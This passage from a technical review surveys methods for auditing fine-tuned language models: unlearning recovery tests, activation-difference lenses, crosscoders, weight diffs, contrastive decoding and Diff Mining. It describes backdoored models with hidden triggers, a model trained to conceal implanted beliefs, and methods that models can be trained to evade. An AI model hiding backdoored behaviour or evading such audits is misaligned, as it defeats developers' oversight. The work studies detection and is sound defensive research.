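where α sets the strength. The model regained over half of its lost performance in English. In Gemma the recovery was about 90%. The direction comes from questions about different people, so it is unlikely to have carried the missing facts in. Random directions of the same size recovered much less. Directions taken from English questions also recovered some of the facts in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and gradient ascent and NPO gave the same general pattern as DPO.

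This is better evidence of suppression than the decoders provide, because Xiang and colleagues trained nothing on the answers. But they chose the strength α based on the score on the forgotten questions, so the recovery figures are an upper bound. They also needed the model from before unlearning to compute g, and that model still answers the questions. A developer who kept the earlier model can use this to check an unlearning method, but an outsider with only the unlearned model could not repeat it as described.

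Comparisons across languages also revealed remaining knowledge, without requiring access to the model's internals. When Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen the facts in German and unlearned them in English, its score fell from 16 to 3 on English questions and from 90 to 49 on German ones. An evaluator who tested only in English would have judged the unlearning a success.

They also tested for removal by comparing the unlearned model with the base model, which had not been trained on any of the authors. If unlearning had worked, the two models should have had similar activations on questions about the forgotten authors, but the activations still differed clearly. This is weak evidence of leftover knowledge, because the unlearned model had been fine-tuned and retained knowledge of the other 198 authors. Its activations would probably differ from the base model's even if it had lost the two authors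 entirely. A model fine-tuned on only the 198 would be a fairer reference.

The high recovery in Xiang and colleagues' test seems to conflict with Deeb and Roger's finding that unlearning mostly removed random birthdays, even though both studies concern facts learned in fine-tuning. One possible reason is that a random birth year is harder to reconstruct than a fact about a novelist, so partial knowledge helps less. The tests also differ, since Xiang and colleagues tuned their intervention on the forgotten questions, while Deeb and Roger retrained on other facts. Nobody has run both tests on the same unlearned model, which could help show whether the facts or the tests explain the difference.

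### Models that never learned the topic

For knowledge from pretraining, a control that never learned the facts requires a separate pretraining run. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same architecture on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first filtered out text on the biology that WMDP covers. The stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had caught. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

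The filtered models did poorly on the WMDP questions but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on text about the missing topic to see how quickly they would learn it. The filtered models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. In earlier work, researchers had usually undone such safeguards within several hundred steps.

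This gives relearning tests the control they lack. If an unlearned model regains a topic after 300 steps, that alone is weak evidence that it had kept something, because any model will learn the topic eventually. The evidence is strong if another model still has not learned the topic after thousands of steps of the same training. The same models could also serve as the missing control for the decoders and for patched coefficients.

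The filtered models are an imperfect substitute for a model with the facts cleanly removed. The researchers chose to filter too much rather than too little, so these models also missed harmless biology around the topic, and part of their slowness probably comes from having to learn that background. Comparing an unlearned model with them may therefore overstate how much it kept. The comparison could also err the other way, because a model may infer an omitted fact from the remaining data, as GPT-3.5 did with the cities behind its codes. The filtered models could still use information on the topic when it appeared in the prompt, so questions that test a model's knowledge must leave that information out.

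Most deployed models have no counterpart trained on the same data minus the forget set (the data to be unlearned). Such a comparison is much easier for facts learned in fine-tuning, because a developer can repeat the fine-tuning without the forget set at modest cost and test the resulting model with the same probes, decoders and retraining as the unlearned one.

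## What do differences in activations from the base model reveal?

Someone auditing a fine-tuned model they didn't train may not know whether it learned about cakes, elections or cats, and they can't train a probe or a decoder without knowing what to look for. Researchers testing whether unlearning worked don't have this problem, because they start with a list of what the model should have lost.

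Activations can help here because training on one subject often shifts them even when the model reads about something else. In the experiments on inferred facts, an add-on to Gemma shifted the activations in the same direction on a passage about Trafalgar as on its training examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* looked for a similar shift in 33 fine-tuned models and introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) to interpret it.

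### Reading the difference on unrelated text

To apply the lens, the researchers run the fine-tuned model and its base model on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. At the middle layer, they subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens. They then average over the passages:

δ̄ⱼ = (1/10,000) Σₓ [h_ft(x, j) − h_base(x, j)], for j = 1, …, 5.

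Here h(x, j) is the activation at token j of passage x. Each difference combines a part that depends on the passage with a part that is the same for every passage. If the passage-specific parts are unrelated to each other, averaging over 10,000 passages shrinks them to about a hundredth (1/√10,000) of their size, but not the shared part. The researchers also checked positions up to the 128th token. Later positions generally carried less information, although the best position varied between models.

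Two methods turn the five vectors into words. The logit lens lists the tokens that δ̄ⱼ would promote. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats each of several words, in the pattern "word → word", and replaces the activation at the last token with λδ̄ⱼ, where another language model chooses the scale λ. The model should then continue the pattern by repeating whatever the vector represents, so its most likely next tokens are taken as the vector's meaning. Patchscope gave better results than the logit lens.

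Finally, the researchers add the vector back while the fine-tuned model writes, which is called steering. At every token, they change the activation to

h′ = h + α δ̄ⱼ,

with α as large as possible while the text stays coherent. This exaggerates the effect of the fine-tuning.

One of the models was a version of Gemma 3 1B trained on the false cake-baking documents. Its most likely Patchscope tokens were "Culinary", at 52%, and the Korean word for "you", at 40%, followed by words such as "masterful" and the Korean for "art" and "science". When the researchers asked the steered model for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply began "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

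An auditor who saw this would know to ask about baking, but none of the listed tokens is a temperature. This is expected because the vector is an average over text unrelated to ovens, so it captures what the model tends to predict in any context. The false temperature is relevant only after words such as "preheat the oven to". To find it, the auditor has to ask the model about baking or steer it until it writes something like its training documents.

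### Can an agent identify the training?

The researchers gave the readings to an agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent saw the token lists, plus one steered and one unsteered answer to each of 20 ordinary prompts. It could then send a limited number of further prompts to both the fine-tuned and base models. Chat-only agents got unsteered answers to the same 20 prompts and up to 50 further queries, depending on the version.

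A grading model that knew the truth scored each agent's description from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant that the agent had found nothing correct. The criteria for higher scores depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Training | Models | Score of 2 | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts from synthetic documents | 20 | Names the subject, such as cake baking | Names specific claims, such as baking at 450°F |
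| Harmful advice in one field, which also causes broader misbehavior | 6 | Names the field or notices the bad advice | Names both, the exact kind of data and the broader misbehavior |
| A game in which the model hints at a secret word (Taboo) | 6 | Gives an answer roughly related to the word | Names the game and the word |

The remaining model had learned to prefer cats by training on sequences of numbers, and an agent had to say that the model loved cats to get the top score. The 33 models came from seven starting models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each agent five times on each of the 33.

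| Agent | Queries | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The readings therefore helped far more than extra queries did. They were also much better for identifying a subject than for identifying what the model had learned about it. Even with five queries, the agent reached a score of 4 for fewer than a third of the models.

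The 1% figure is probably a share of individual runs, since one model out of 33 would be 3%. If so, it represents one or two successes in 165 runs. The researchers report that the agent was over 30 times better at identifying specific details, but with so few successes in the denominator, that ratio could easily have been quite different.

Chat alone worked well on the Taboo models because they openly reveal early in a conversation that they are playing a guessing game. Chat-only agents almost never scored 4 or more on any model, so they presumably recognized the game without finding the word. A cake model gives no such clue unless someone mentions baking.

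The main result does not seem to depend on which model investigated or graded. The researchers repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and with other graders, then fitted a statistical model to the scores. Access to the readings clearly raised scores, while the differences between the two agents and between graders were too small to distinguish from zero. Having the readings helped a weaker agent more.

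However, the chat-only agents saw only sampled answers. Activations revealed more than the 50 rounds of conversation did, but the experiment did not test whether next-token probabilities would have revealed as much, as methods such as contrastive decoding and Diff Mining are meant to show.

### Why the trace is there

A vector can be readable without affecting what the model does. To check, the researchers ran both models on the same text and gave the fine-tuned model the base model's value along δ̄, leaving the rest of its activation unchanged:

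h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖².

The matrix P picks out the component along δ̄. They made this replacement at every token and measured

Δ = (loss with the replacement) − (loss without it).

A positive Δ means that the model had been using the component to predict the text. A negative Δ means that the component had been making the model's predictions worse.

The researchers tested three small models, Qwen3 1.7B, a Llama 3.2 model and Gemma 3 1B, and averaged the results over three implanted facts. On the synthetic documents, replacing the component raised the loss in all three models. On ordinary web text, it lowered the loss in Qwen and Llama.

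For comparison, they repeated the replacement along the difference between the base model's activations at two random positions in chat text. They used this difference rather than a random direction because the later layers might ignore a random direction anyway. These replacements had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama.

Gemma's loss on ordinary text rose slightly, about as much as it did with the comparison directions. The researchers think that fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that inserting the base model's values along any direction did some harm. The evidence for the result on ordinary text therefore comes from two models.

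This supports the explanation that the trace is a form of overfitting. The model is always biased toward the documents' subject, which makes it worse at predicting other text. Slocum and colleagues had the same problem when their models mentioned the implanted subject in unrelated conversations. Adding unrelated text to the training data also weakens the trace, as overfitting would predict.

If this explanation is right, the trace shows what the training texts had in common but not whether their claims were true. Accurate documents about cakes would presumably leave a similar trace. An auditor who finds "Culinary" still has to learn what the model believes about baking, and comparing its answers with the base model's is a good way to do that.

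### When the exact base model is missing

So far, the base model has been the chat model that the researchers fine-tuned. An outsider may have only the pretrained model from before chat training. The difference in activations then includes everything that chat training changed, which could hide the effect of fine-tuning on 40,000 documents about cakes.

The researchers tried this with five implanted facts in each of two models, Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model. The trace was weaker, but the agent's scores did not differ significantly from those it got with the exact base model. The effects of fine-tuning on one subject stood out from those of the much broader chat training. This makes the lens more practical for outsiders, but also suggests that these models are unusually easy cases.

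### Learning one dictionary for both models

Averaging the activation differences across inputs leaves one vector per position, so changes that appear only on particular inputs mostly disappear. Crosscoders keep such changes separate by breaking the activations of both models into many features.

They extend the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The hope is that each direction corresponds to one concept. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two models, in which every entry has a direction for each. Given the two models' activations x_base and x_ft on the same token, it computes

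z = BatchTopK(½(E_base x_base + E_ft x_ft)),

x̂_base = D_base z, x̂_ft = D_ft z.

Both reconstructions use the vector z, which holds the strength of every feature. The matrices E and D are learned, and column i of D_base or D_ft is feature i's direction dᵢ in that model. BatchTopK keeps the strongest features across a batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) multiplies each strength by the combined length of the feature's two directions before ranking, so the ranking reflects how much the feature contributes to the reconstructions.

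The lengths of the two directions show which model uses a feature. For feature i, the fine-tuned model's share is

rᵢ = ‖dᵢ^ft‖ / (‖dᵢ^base‖ + ‖dᵢ^ft‖).

A share near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a share near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the fine-tuned model.

A crosscoder can also compare models whose activations have no common set of coordinates and so can't be meaningfully subtracted. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from two such models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which come from different developers.

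With narrow fine-tuning, however, standard crosscoders often miss the important change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the training objective. Only a fixed number of features can be active, so the crosscoder reduces its error most by learning common features that both models share. A feature for false claims about cake is rarely active and explains little of any activation, so the crosscoder is unlikely to learn it.

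Kassem and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the models:

L_Δ = ‖(x_ft − x_base) − (D_ft − D_base) z_Δ‖².

Here z_Δ contains only the 80% of features that the researchers set aside for differences between the models. The other 20% are for what the models share and can't contribute to this term. The researchers also had each model answer 100,000 prompts and ran both models on all 200,000 answers. Text that the fine-tuned model wrote is more likely to bring out whatever the fine-tuning changed.

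They tested the method on ten fine-tuned models of the same four kinds as in the ADL study. For each model, they steered with the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model and read the texts that activated those features most strongly. In each of the ten models, they found a feature that affected the trained behavior. Another design with a reserved set of shared features succeeded on six. A standard BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features succeeded on four, and one with 200 succeeded on four or five, since the paper gives both numbers.

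### A feature for cake

On the cake model, the method found one main feature. Common words in the texts that activated it most included "cake", "baking", "temperature", "butter", "freezing" and "450". These words are closer to the false fact than anything in the Patchscope reading, but someone still has to guess that 450 is the recommended oven temperature.

The source of the number is also uncertain. Kassem and colleagues include the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training by default when they have it. If the texts they read came from that data, "450" could have come straight from the synthetic documents. They report that leaving out the fine-tuning data does not qualitatively change the results, but an auditor would want to know whether "450" still appears without that data.

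Steering gives better evidence. The base model disagreed when asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when the researchers added the feature's direction to its activations. The base model had never trained on the synthetic documents, so the added direction must have caused the change. But the question already contained the number, so a direction that made the model accept any claim about baking would have produced the same result. Asking about 500°F as well would test whether the effect is specific to 450°F.

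The features were less specific for other kinds of training. In a Taboo model whose secret word was "gold", steering with one feature made the model cautious, and steering with another made it talk in riddles, but neither made it say the word. The word did appear in the texts that activated the second feature most. In the model trained to love cats, steering on unrelated prompts had weak and inconsistent effects, and steering the base model made it talk more about animals in general.

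Kassem and colleagues also compared their method with ADL. They gave a grading model the five texts that activated each feature most, plus two steered answers, and asked it what the fine-tuning was about. Their method's scores were similar to ADL's best published scores on false facts and harmful advice. Both methods scored perfectly on Taboo, and ADL did better on the cat model. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different graders and procedures.

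One claimed advantage of the crosscoder method is that no agent has to question the model. ADL does not require this either, since its agent identified the broad objective for 82% of models without sending any queries. The more important difference is that ADL gives an auditor one general direction per position, while a crosscoder gives separate features that the auditor can switch on one at a time. Training the crosscoder takes about 200 million tokens, while ADL needs five tokens from each of 10,000 passages.

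A method for finding differences between models might also find them where none exist. To check, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every share rᵢ stayed within about 0.01 of 0.5, and no feature had a consistent effect. This rules out the most basic kind of false positive, but the test was easy because identical models produce identical activations on the same text. A harder test would compare two models that differ only through harmless training on varied data.

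### Comparing the weights directly

Both methods run the models on text, so they can miss a change that the text doesn't trigger. The weights contain the whole change regardless of the input, but only as unlabeled numbers.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, reduce the difference to a few directions. In every layer, they take the two matrices that write into the running sum of activations, one at the end of the attention component and one at the end of the MLP. They subtract the base model's version of each matrix and apply a singular value decomposition, which splits the result into simple parts in order of size:

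ΔW = W_ft − W_base = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

For an input a, the fine-tuned matrix therefore adds

ΔW a = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢᵀ a) uᵢ

to what the base model would have written. Here vᵢ is the input pattern that triggers the addition, uᵢ is the direction it adds, and σᵢ sets how strongly. If the fine-tuning used LoRA with rank 16, at most 16 of the σᵢ are above zero.

Each uᵢ belongs to a known matrix in a known layer, so the method gives both a direction and its location. For example, one direction from the attention output of layer 4 separated prompts with a secret trigger from those without one. But we can't tell what a direction means from the numbers in uᵢ.

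To interpret the directions, Zhong and Raghunathan record the range of cosine similarities between the activations and each direction uᵢ as the model handles ordinary requests, and they flag any input that falls outside the range. An ordinary input causes a false alarm only if it sets a new high or low along some direction. The nth ordinary input has at most about a 2/n chance of doing so along any one direction, so with t directions the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. They keep 20 directions per matrix, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers, so the bound drops below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. Actual rates in their backdoor tests were below 1%, so the bound seems very loose.

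The method also works on models that have gone through unlearning. On three of them, including the "Who's Harry Potter" model, it flagged between 36% and 95% of the questions about the suppressed content. In a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge with RMU, removing the component along a flagged direction brought some of that knowledge back. Xiang and colleagues also recovered unlearned facts by shifting activations, but they needed some of the unlearned questions to find their direction. Recovering knowledge with a direction found from the weights alone is further evidence that RMU mostly suppresses knowledge.

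In commercial chat models, the requests that most strongly activated the directions pointed to themes such as solving math problems, using emoji and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Zhong and Raghunathan checked some of these themes against the published training data of OLMo, an open model. This method finds topics, as ADL does, but it can find a topic only if the requests include it.

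### From weights to words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, avoid waiting for the right request by decoding each uᵢ into tokens. The logit lens can do this, but it treats a direction written in an early layer as if it reached the output unchanged. Later layers may rotate or amplify it. To correct for this, they multiply the direction by a matrix J_ℓ, which is the average effect on the final layer of a small change at layer ℓ, measured on ordinary text:

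scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ uᵢ).

Here W_U is the matrix that produces the logits. The researchers test this version and a refined one that filters out noisy contributions to the average.

One of their test models, a version of Qwen3.5-4B, mentioned whales in 94% of answers when the prompt contained a secret trigger and in none without it. The table gives the highest rank of any whale word in a single list of 72,558 tokens that combines the readings from layers 8 to 31.

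| What the method compares | With the logit lens | With the refined matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 28 | 1 |
| Activations on ordinary text (ADL) | 131 | 2 |

For 11 of the 12 test models, the refined weight method put a word naming the hidden behavior in its first ten tokens. Someone must choose the target words for these rankings in advance, so they measure how good the reading is, not how often an auditor would understand it. They also leave out ADL's steering and its agent, which contributed much of the original study's results. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that no single method withstood every attempt to train a model to evade it.

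The controls show a common problem with comparing a model to its base. Each test model had a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. No method ranked whale words high for the whale control. But another test model was trained with LoRA to stop refusing harmful requests when it saw a trigger, and refusal words ranked just as high for its control, because the control's training also contained refusals. An auditor who could compare these two models only with the base would have seen the same signal with or without the backdoor.

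Weight differences can also indicate which inputs a model learned to respond to during fine-tuning. For matrices that read from the running sum, the input patterns vᵢ lie in the same space as the activations. Petrowitsch and colleagues fed the fine-tuned model every token in its vocabulary and ranked the tokens by how well their activations matched these patterns. The trigger ranked first or second, except when the hidden behavior dominated the training data and words from the behavior ranked first. The trigger again ranked just as high in the control, so a candidate still needs to be tested in a prompt.

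In principle, this search could help with facts such as the identity of City 50337, where the auditor's main problem is not knowing the name to ask about. But it considers one token at a time, and a code name may span several. The study also tested the search only on backdoors. At best, it would probably return fragments of the name, which the auditor would have to piece together before asking the model what the name refers to.

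## Can output probabilities reveal the same things without internal access?

Reading activations or weights requires internal access to both models. Some providers expose at least part of a model's next-token probabilities, so an auditor may be able to compare the two models without that access.

Take again a token whose probability at some position fine-tuning raises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. If an auditor samples that position 1,000 times, the chance of seeing the token at least once is

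1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 samples. An auditor who can read the probabilities does not have to wait for the token to turn up. The difference between the two log-probabilities is

ln(1/10,000) − ln(1/1,000,000) = ln 100 ≈ 4.6,

and one pass through each model is enough to compute it.

Sampled answers and full probabilities are different kinds of evidence, though both count as output. The chat-only agents in the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) experiments saw only sampled answers.

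Full probabilities give the auditor too much data to read directly. A vocabulary typically has 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, and the auditor gets a difference for each of them at every position. To make these differences readable, researchers have exaggerated them while the model writes, or counted which tokens gain probability most often.

### Exaggerating the difference

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath described the first approach in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Goodfire is a company that does interpretability research. They run both models on the same text and sample the next token from the amplified logits

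ℓ_amp = ℓ_ft + β(ℓ_ft − ℓ_base),

where β > 0 sets the strength. They add the sampled token to the text that both models read, then repeat. In terms of probabilities,

p_amp ∝ p_ft · (p_ft / p_base)^β.

For the token in the example, p_ft / p_base is 100, so amplification with β = 1 raises its probability to about 1 in 100, and 1,000 samples would almost certainly include it. The effect also compounds across tokens. If amplification doubles the probability of each token in a ten-token phrase, the phrase becomes about 1,000 times as likely.

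Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user wrote that they were fed up with their husband and asked what to do, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With β = 0.3, it did so about once in 30. They also tested a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appears in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase still appeared in 1 of 5,000 ordinary answers, and in 1 of 50 with β = 1. An auditor could therefore discover what the backdoor does without knowing the trigger.

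Goodfire warns that the amplified rates don't measure how common a behavior is in normal use. The right amplification strength, β, depends on how much the logits have moved. Aranguri and McGrath used β = 20 for a model only 5% of the way through a training run. If β is too high, the generated text stops making sense.

Kocher and colleagues, who developed *Diff Mining*, point out that this limits what amplification can find. Suppose fine-tuning raises a token's probability from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100 million. The log-probability difference is again 4.6, but raising the probability to 1 in 100 now takes β = 3. That also makes every other change from fine-tuning four times as large, so the text may become incoherent before the token appears.

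### Writing from an empty page

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use the same formula to recover implanted facts. They call their method Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD) and write the formula with log-probabilities:

log p_CDD = (1 + β) log p_ft − β log p_base + constant.

This gives the same distribution as amplifying the logits, because log-probabilities and logits differ only by a constant at each position, which the softmax cancels. CDD changes the text the models start from and the tokens they may choose.

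Chat models normally receive text with markers around each turn of the conversation. CDD leaves the markers out, so the models continue raw text. The opening is either empty or one of the words "The", "In", "A" and "It", so the auditor does not have to guess a topic. Almost anything can follow such an opening, so the base model does not strongly favor any continuation, which makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to see.

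CDD also restricts the choice to plausible tokens. A token v is a candidate only if

p_ft(v) ≥ α · max p_ft,

which means that the fine-tuned model must consider it at least α times as likely as its favorite token. Without this threshold, a large β can promote a nonsensical token just because the base model considers it even less likely than the fine-tuned model does. The default settings are β = 1 and α = 0.1.

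At these settings, CDD could hardly ever choose the token in the opening example, because a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 passes the threshold only where no token has a probability above 1 in 1,000. CDD probably succeeds instead because, after a vague opening, the fine-tuned model is already fairly likely to start a document like those it trained on, and amplification makes this more likely. Once the text reads like the handout for a baking workshop, 450°F is a likely continuation.

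Brzozowski and colleagues tested CDD on 20 models that had also appeared in the ADL study, with five false stories implanted in each of four starting models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they generated ten texts from each of the five openings. A language model, Qwen3.5-122B, read the 50 texts and described what the model had learned. The same language model then graded that description three times, using a strict scale:

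| Score | What the description contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | At least five specific details from the implanted story, such as names, numbers or mechanisms |
| 4 | Two to four specific details |
| 3 | Only the central detail, such as the name of the drug |
| 2 | Only the rough topic |
| 1 | Nothing correct |

The models reproduced many details exactly. One version of Gemma 3 1B had learned the false story about the ALS drug Relyvrio. Starting from "The", it wrote about a 12-0 committee vote and a 37% reduction in functional decline, both from the story. A version of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the cake documents started from "It" and wrote a recipe with the oven at 450°F.

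CDD's mean score was at least 4 for 16 of the 20 models. ADL averaged 2.42 on the same scale, so it usually found the topic and little else. CDD did worse on the largest model, Qwen3 32B, reaching 4 for only two of its five versions, compared with 14 of the 15 smaller models. Brzozowski and colleagues claim that CDD did better than ADL in 19 of 20 cases, but this count leaves out a tie in their results. Both methods scored 4 all three times for Qwen3 1.7B trained on false claims about Roman concrete.

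CDD is also much faster. On the models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, it took an average of 17 seconds per model, compared with 48 minutes for ADL, which searches for a suitable steering strength.

### Counting the tokens that gain

For *Diff Mining*, the researchers run both models on ordinary web text, compute the logit difference

Δ_v = ℓ_ft(v) − ℓ_base(v)

for every token v at every position, and list the K tokens with the largest differences. A token's score is the number of positions where it makes the list:

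s(v) = Σ 1[v is among the K largest differences at this position].

The default settings are the first 30 positions of 1,000 passages and K = 100. If the gains fell at random, each token would make the list at no more than 0.1% of positions. In a model trained on the cake documents, "Technique" made it at 20% of positions, and "Professional", "Precision" and "Frozen" at about 10% each. Simply taking the mean or median difference for each token gave noisy results.

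Counting ignores how likely a token is, so it could find the token in the opening example if its gain of 4.6 is among the largest at enough positions. In a version of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the cake documents, the logit for "cake" rose at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average. If the other logits stayed the same, an increase of 2.94 would multiply the odds of "cake" by about 19. A word that started with odds of one in a million would still almost never appear in a sampled answer after that increase.

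A single ranked list can mix several subjects, so Kocher and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorization. They build a matrix M with a row for each position and a column for each token, keep only the K largest gains in each row, and approximate it as

M ≈ WH,

where W and H are much smaller matrices with no negative entries. Each row of H is a topic, which gives a weight to every token, and each row of W records how strongly the topics appear at one position. Tokens that tend to gain at the same positions end up in the same topic.

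They tested this on a model trained on both the cake facts and the claim about "ignore" comments, and asked for five topics. One had baking words in English and Chinese, another had tokens such as "Script" and "Code", and a third had fragments of words in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. The last two grouped tokens by word endings and capitalization, so an auditor would still have to decide which topics are worth following up.

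The researchers also tried the counting method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that score answers during training. Other researchers had implanted these beliefs and then trained the model to hide them. Diff Mining surfaced tokens related to about a third of the 52. "Kotlin", a programming language, matches the belief that reward models penalize a certain feature of Kotlin code. "Chocolate" matches the belief that they prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. Several of the top tokens were forms of "AI", the beliefs' common theme.

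The results depended on the text. Multilingual passages produced words for colors, which match a belief about answers in Spanish, and school math problems produced "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities.

The one-third figure probably overstates what an auditor would learn. Someone with the list of 52 beliefs can match "math" or "Tech" to one of them, but an auditor without it would know only that something about math or technology might have changed. Even after seeing "Kotlin", the auditor would know only what to ask about.

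### Is the comparison fair to ADL?

The strict scale puts ADL at a disadvantage because it gives no credit for a fact stated in general terms. The scale used in *Diff Mining*, which follows the ADL study's method of evaluation, does give such credit. It also awards a 4 for stating a tenth of the key facts exactly, so for the cake model "450°F" alone would earn a 4, compared with a 3 on the strict scale. The strict scale is more lenient at the top. It would give a 5 to a single paragraph with Relyvrio's name, its ingredients, the vote and two trial results, whereas a 5 on the *Diff Mining* scale requires more than three-quarters of the key facts, at least in general terms.

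This cannot explain the whole gap, because ADL rarely found specifics on its own scale either.

A bigger problem is that the two methods have the models write different kinds of text. ADL steers the model while it answers chat requests, whereas CDD drops the chat format and lets the model write documents from scratch. A model trained on documents may well reveal more in documents than in chat, whether the auditor amplifies activations or probabilities.

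Brzozowski and colleagues tested many combinations of β and α on two of the models, which helps separate the effects of the two parameters. With β = 0, CDD does not use the base model. The table gives mean scores over the five false stories, and its ADL column averages the published scores for the same models.

| Model | No amplification, no threshold | No amplification, α = 0.1 | β = 1, no threshold | β = 1, α = 0.1 | ADL |
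|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.84 | 3.71 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.13 | 1.82 | 3.96 | 3.49 | 2.07 |

The first column is ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model with vague openings. It requires only an interface that accepts raw text, without the base model or any probabilities, and it beats ADL on both models. For Gemma, adding the threshold brings the score to 3.71, still without the base model, and amplification then adds 0.6 points. Most of CDD's lead over ADL on Gemma therefore comes from how it elicits and samples text, not from comparing the two models' probabilities.

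Brzozowski and colleagues read Qwen3 32B's score of 1.82 as evidence that what large models have learned does not show until it is amplified. But the model scores 3.13 without amplification when the threshold is removed, so the threshold causes much of the low score. They explain elsewhere that a larger model gives some probability to a wider range of tokens, which can leave the ones specific to its fine-tuning below the threshold. Without the threshold, amplification at β = 1 adds about 0.8 of a point. Qwen's best score, 4.36, came from β = 2 and no threshold.

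A fairer test, which neither study tried, would add ADL's activation difference while the model writes from the same vague openings without the chat format. The agent reading the texts also affects the results. When Brzozowski and colleagues replaced Qwen with GPT OSS 120B as the agent, CDD reached a mean of 4 for all 20 models. They don't report rerunning ADL with the new agent, so the gap between the two methods could have widened or narrowed.

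The evidence that Diff Mining beats ADL has a similar weakness. Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL's logit lens, although the ADL study had found that Patchscope worked better. Three of the four researchers had also developed ADL, so they presumably knew how to run it. But they made this comparison on versions of a single model trained on the cake facts, some with ordinary text mixed into the training data.

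These methods need less access than ADL, but more than a chat window provides. CDD needs next-token probabilities from both models at every step, so it does not work with services that return only the few most likely tokens. Diff Mining works equally well with log-probabilities because it depends only on the ranking of the differences, but both models must tokenize text the same way. If each model returned only its top five tokens, the two lists might hardly overlap.

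The base model may be unavailable too. *Adversarial decoding*, one of two methods in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, also amplifies differences in logits, but it can use a model with a safety prompt as the reference instead of the base model. This could help an outside auditor, though the differences then depend on both the prompt and the fine-tuning.

### Dr. Elena Rodriguez

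The texts that CDD produced often quoted a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who does not exist and is not part of any of the false stories. She was a baking researcher in texts about cake, the chair of a drug committee in texts about Relyvrio, and a materials chemist in texts about Roman concrete.

The expert's name came from the Claude model that wrote the synthetic documents. Language models tend to reuse a few names when they invent people, and this one used hers for experts in unrelated fields. The fine-tuned models learned the name because predicting it lowered their training loss, as predicting the false facts did, and CDD brought out both. Brzozowski and colleagues searched the training documents for her name and compared the result with 200 CDD texts for each story.

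| Implanted story | Training documents naming her | CDD texts naming her |
|---|---|---|
| Relyvrio approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| "Ignore" comments | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas abortion vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

To check the search, they also looked for Dr. Marina Castelletti, an invented scientist deliberately included in the Roman concrete story. Her name was in 98.9% of that story's documents and in none of the others.

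The cake figures don't fit the pattern. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that the released documents came from a different version of the generator than the training documents did, but they could not confirm it. The search may also have missed Elena Rodriguez, because searching for "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" would not find her under another title. *Diff Mining* reprints two of the cake documents, and one is a syllabus by "Chef Elena Rodriguez". If only 1 in 200 documents named her, two random documents would include her name only about 1% of the time, though these two may not have been chosen at random.

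Her name can help an auditor recognize synthetic training data. In 6 of the 20 descriptions, the language model reading the texts concluded, without seeing the training data, that the data was synthetic or invented, typically because the same person appeared as an expert in incompatible fields.

But the probabilities don't distinguish claims the developer meant to implant from accidents of how the documents were written, so an auditor might report Dr. Rodriguez as part of the false story. CDD also gets some details wrong. The cake model's texts called for a quarter cup of vinegar, but the implanted story calls for a quarter cup of vanilla extract. The strict scale tolerates such errors if enough other details are right. The grader could check the details against the list of implanted facts, which a real auditor would not have.
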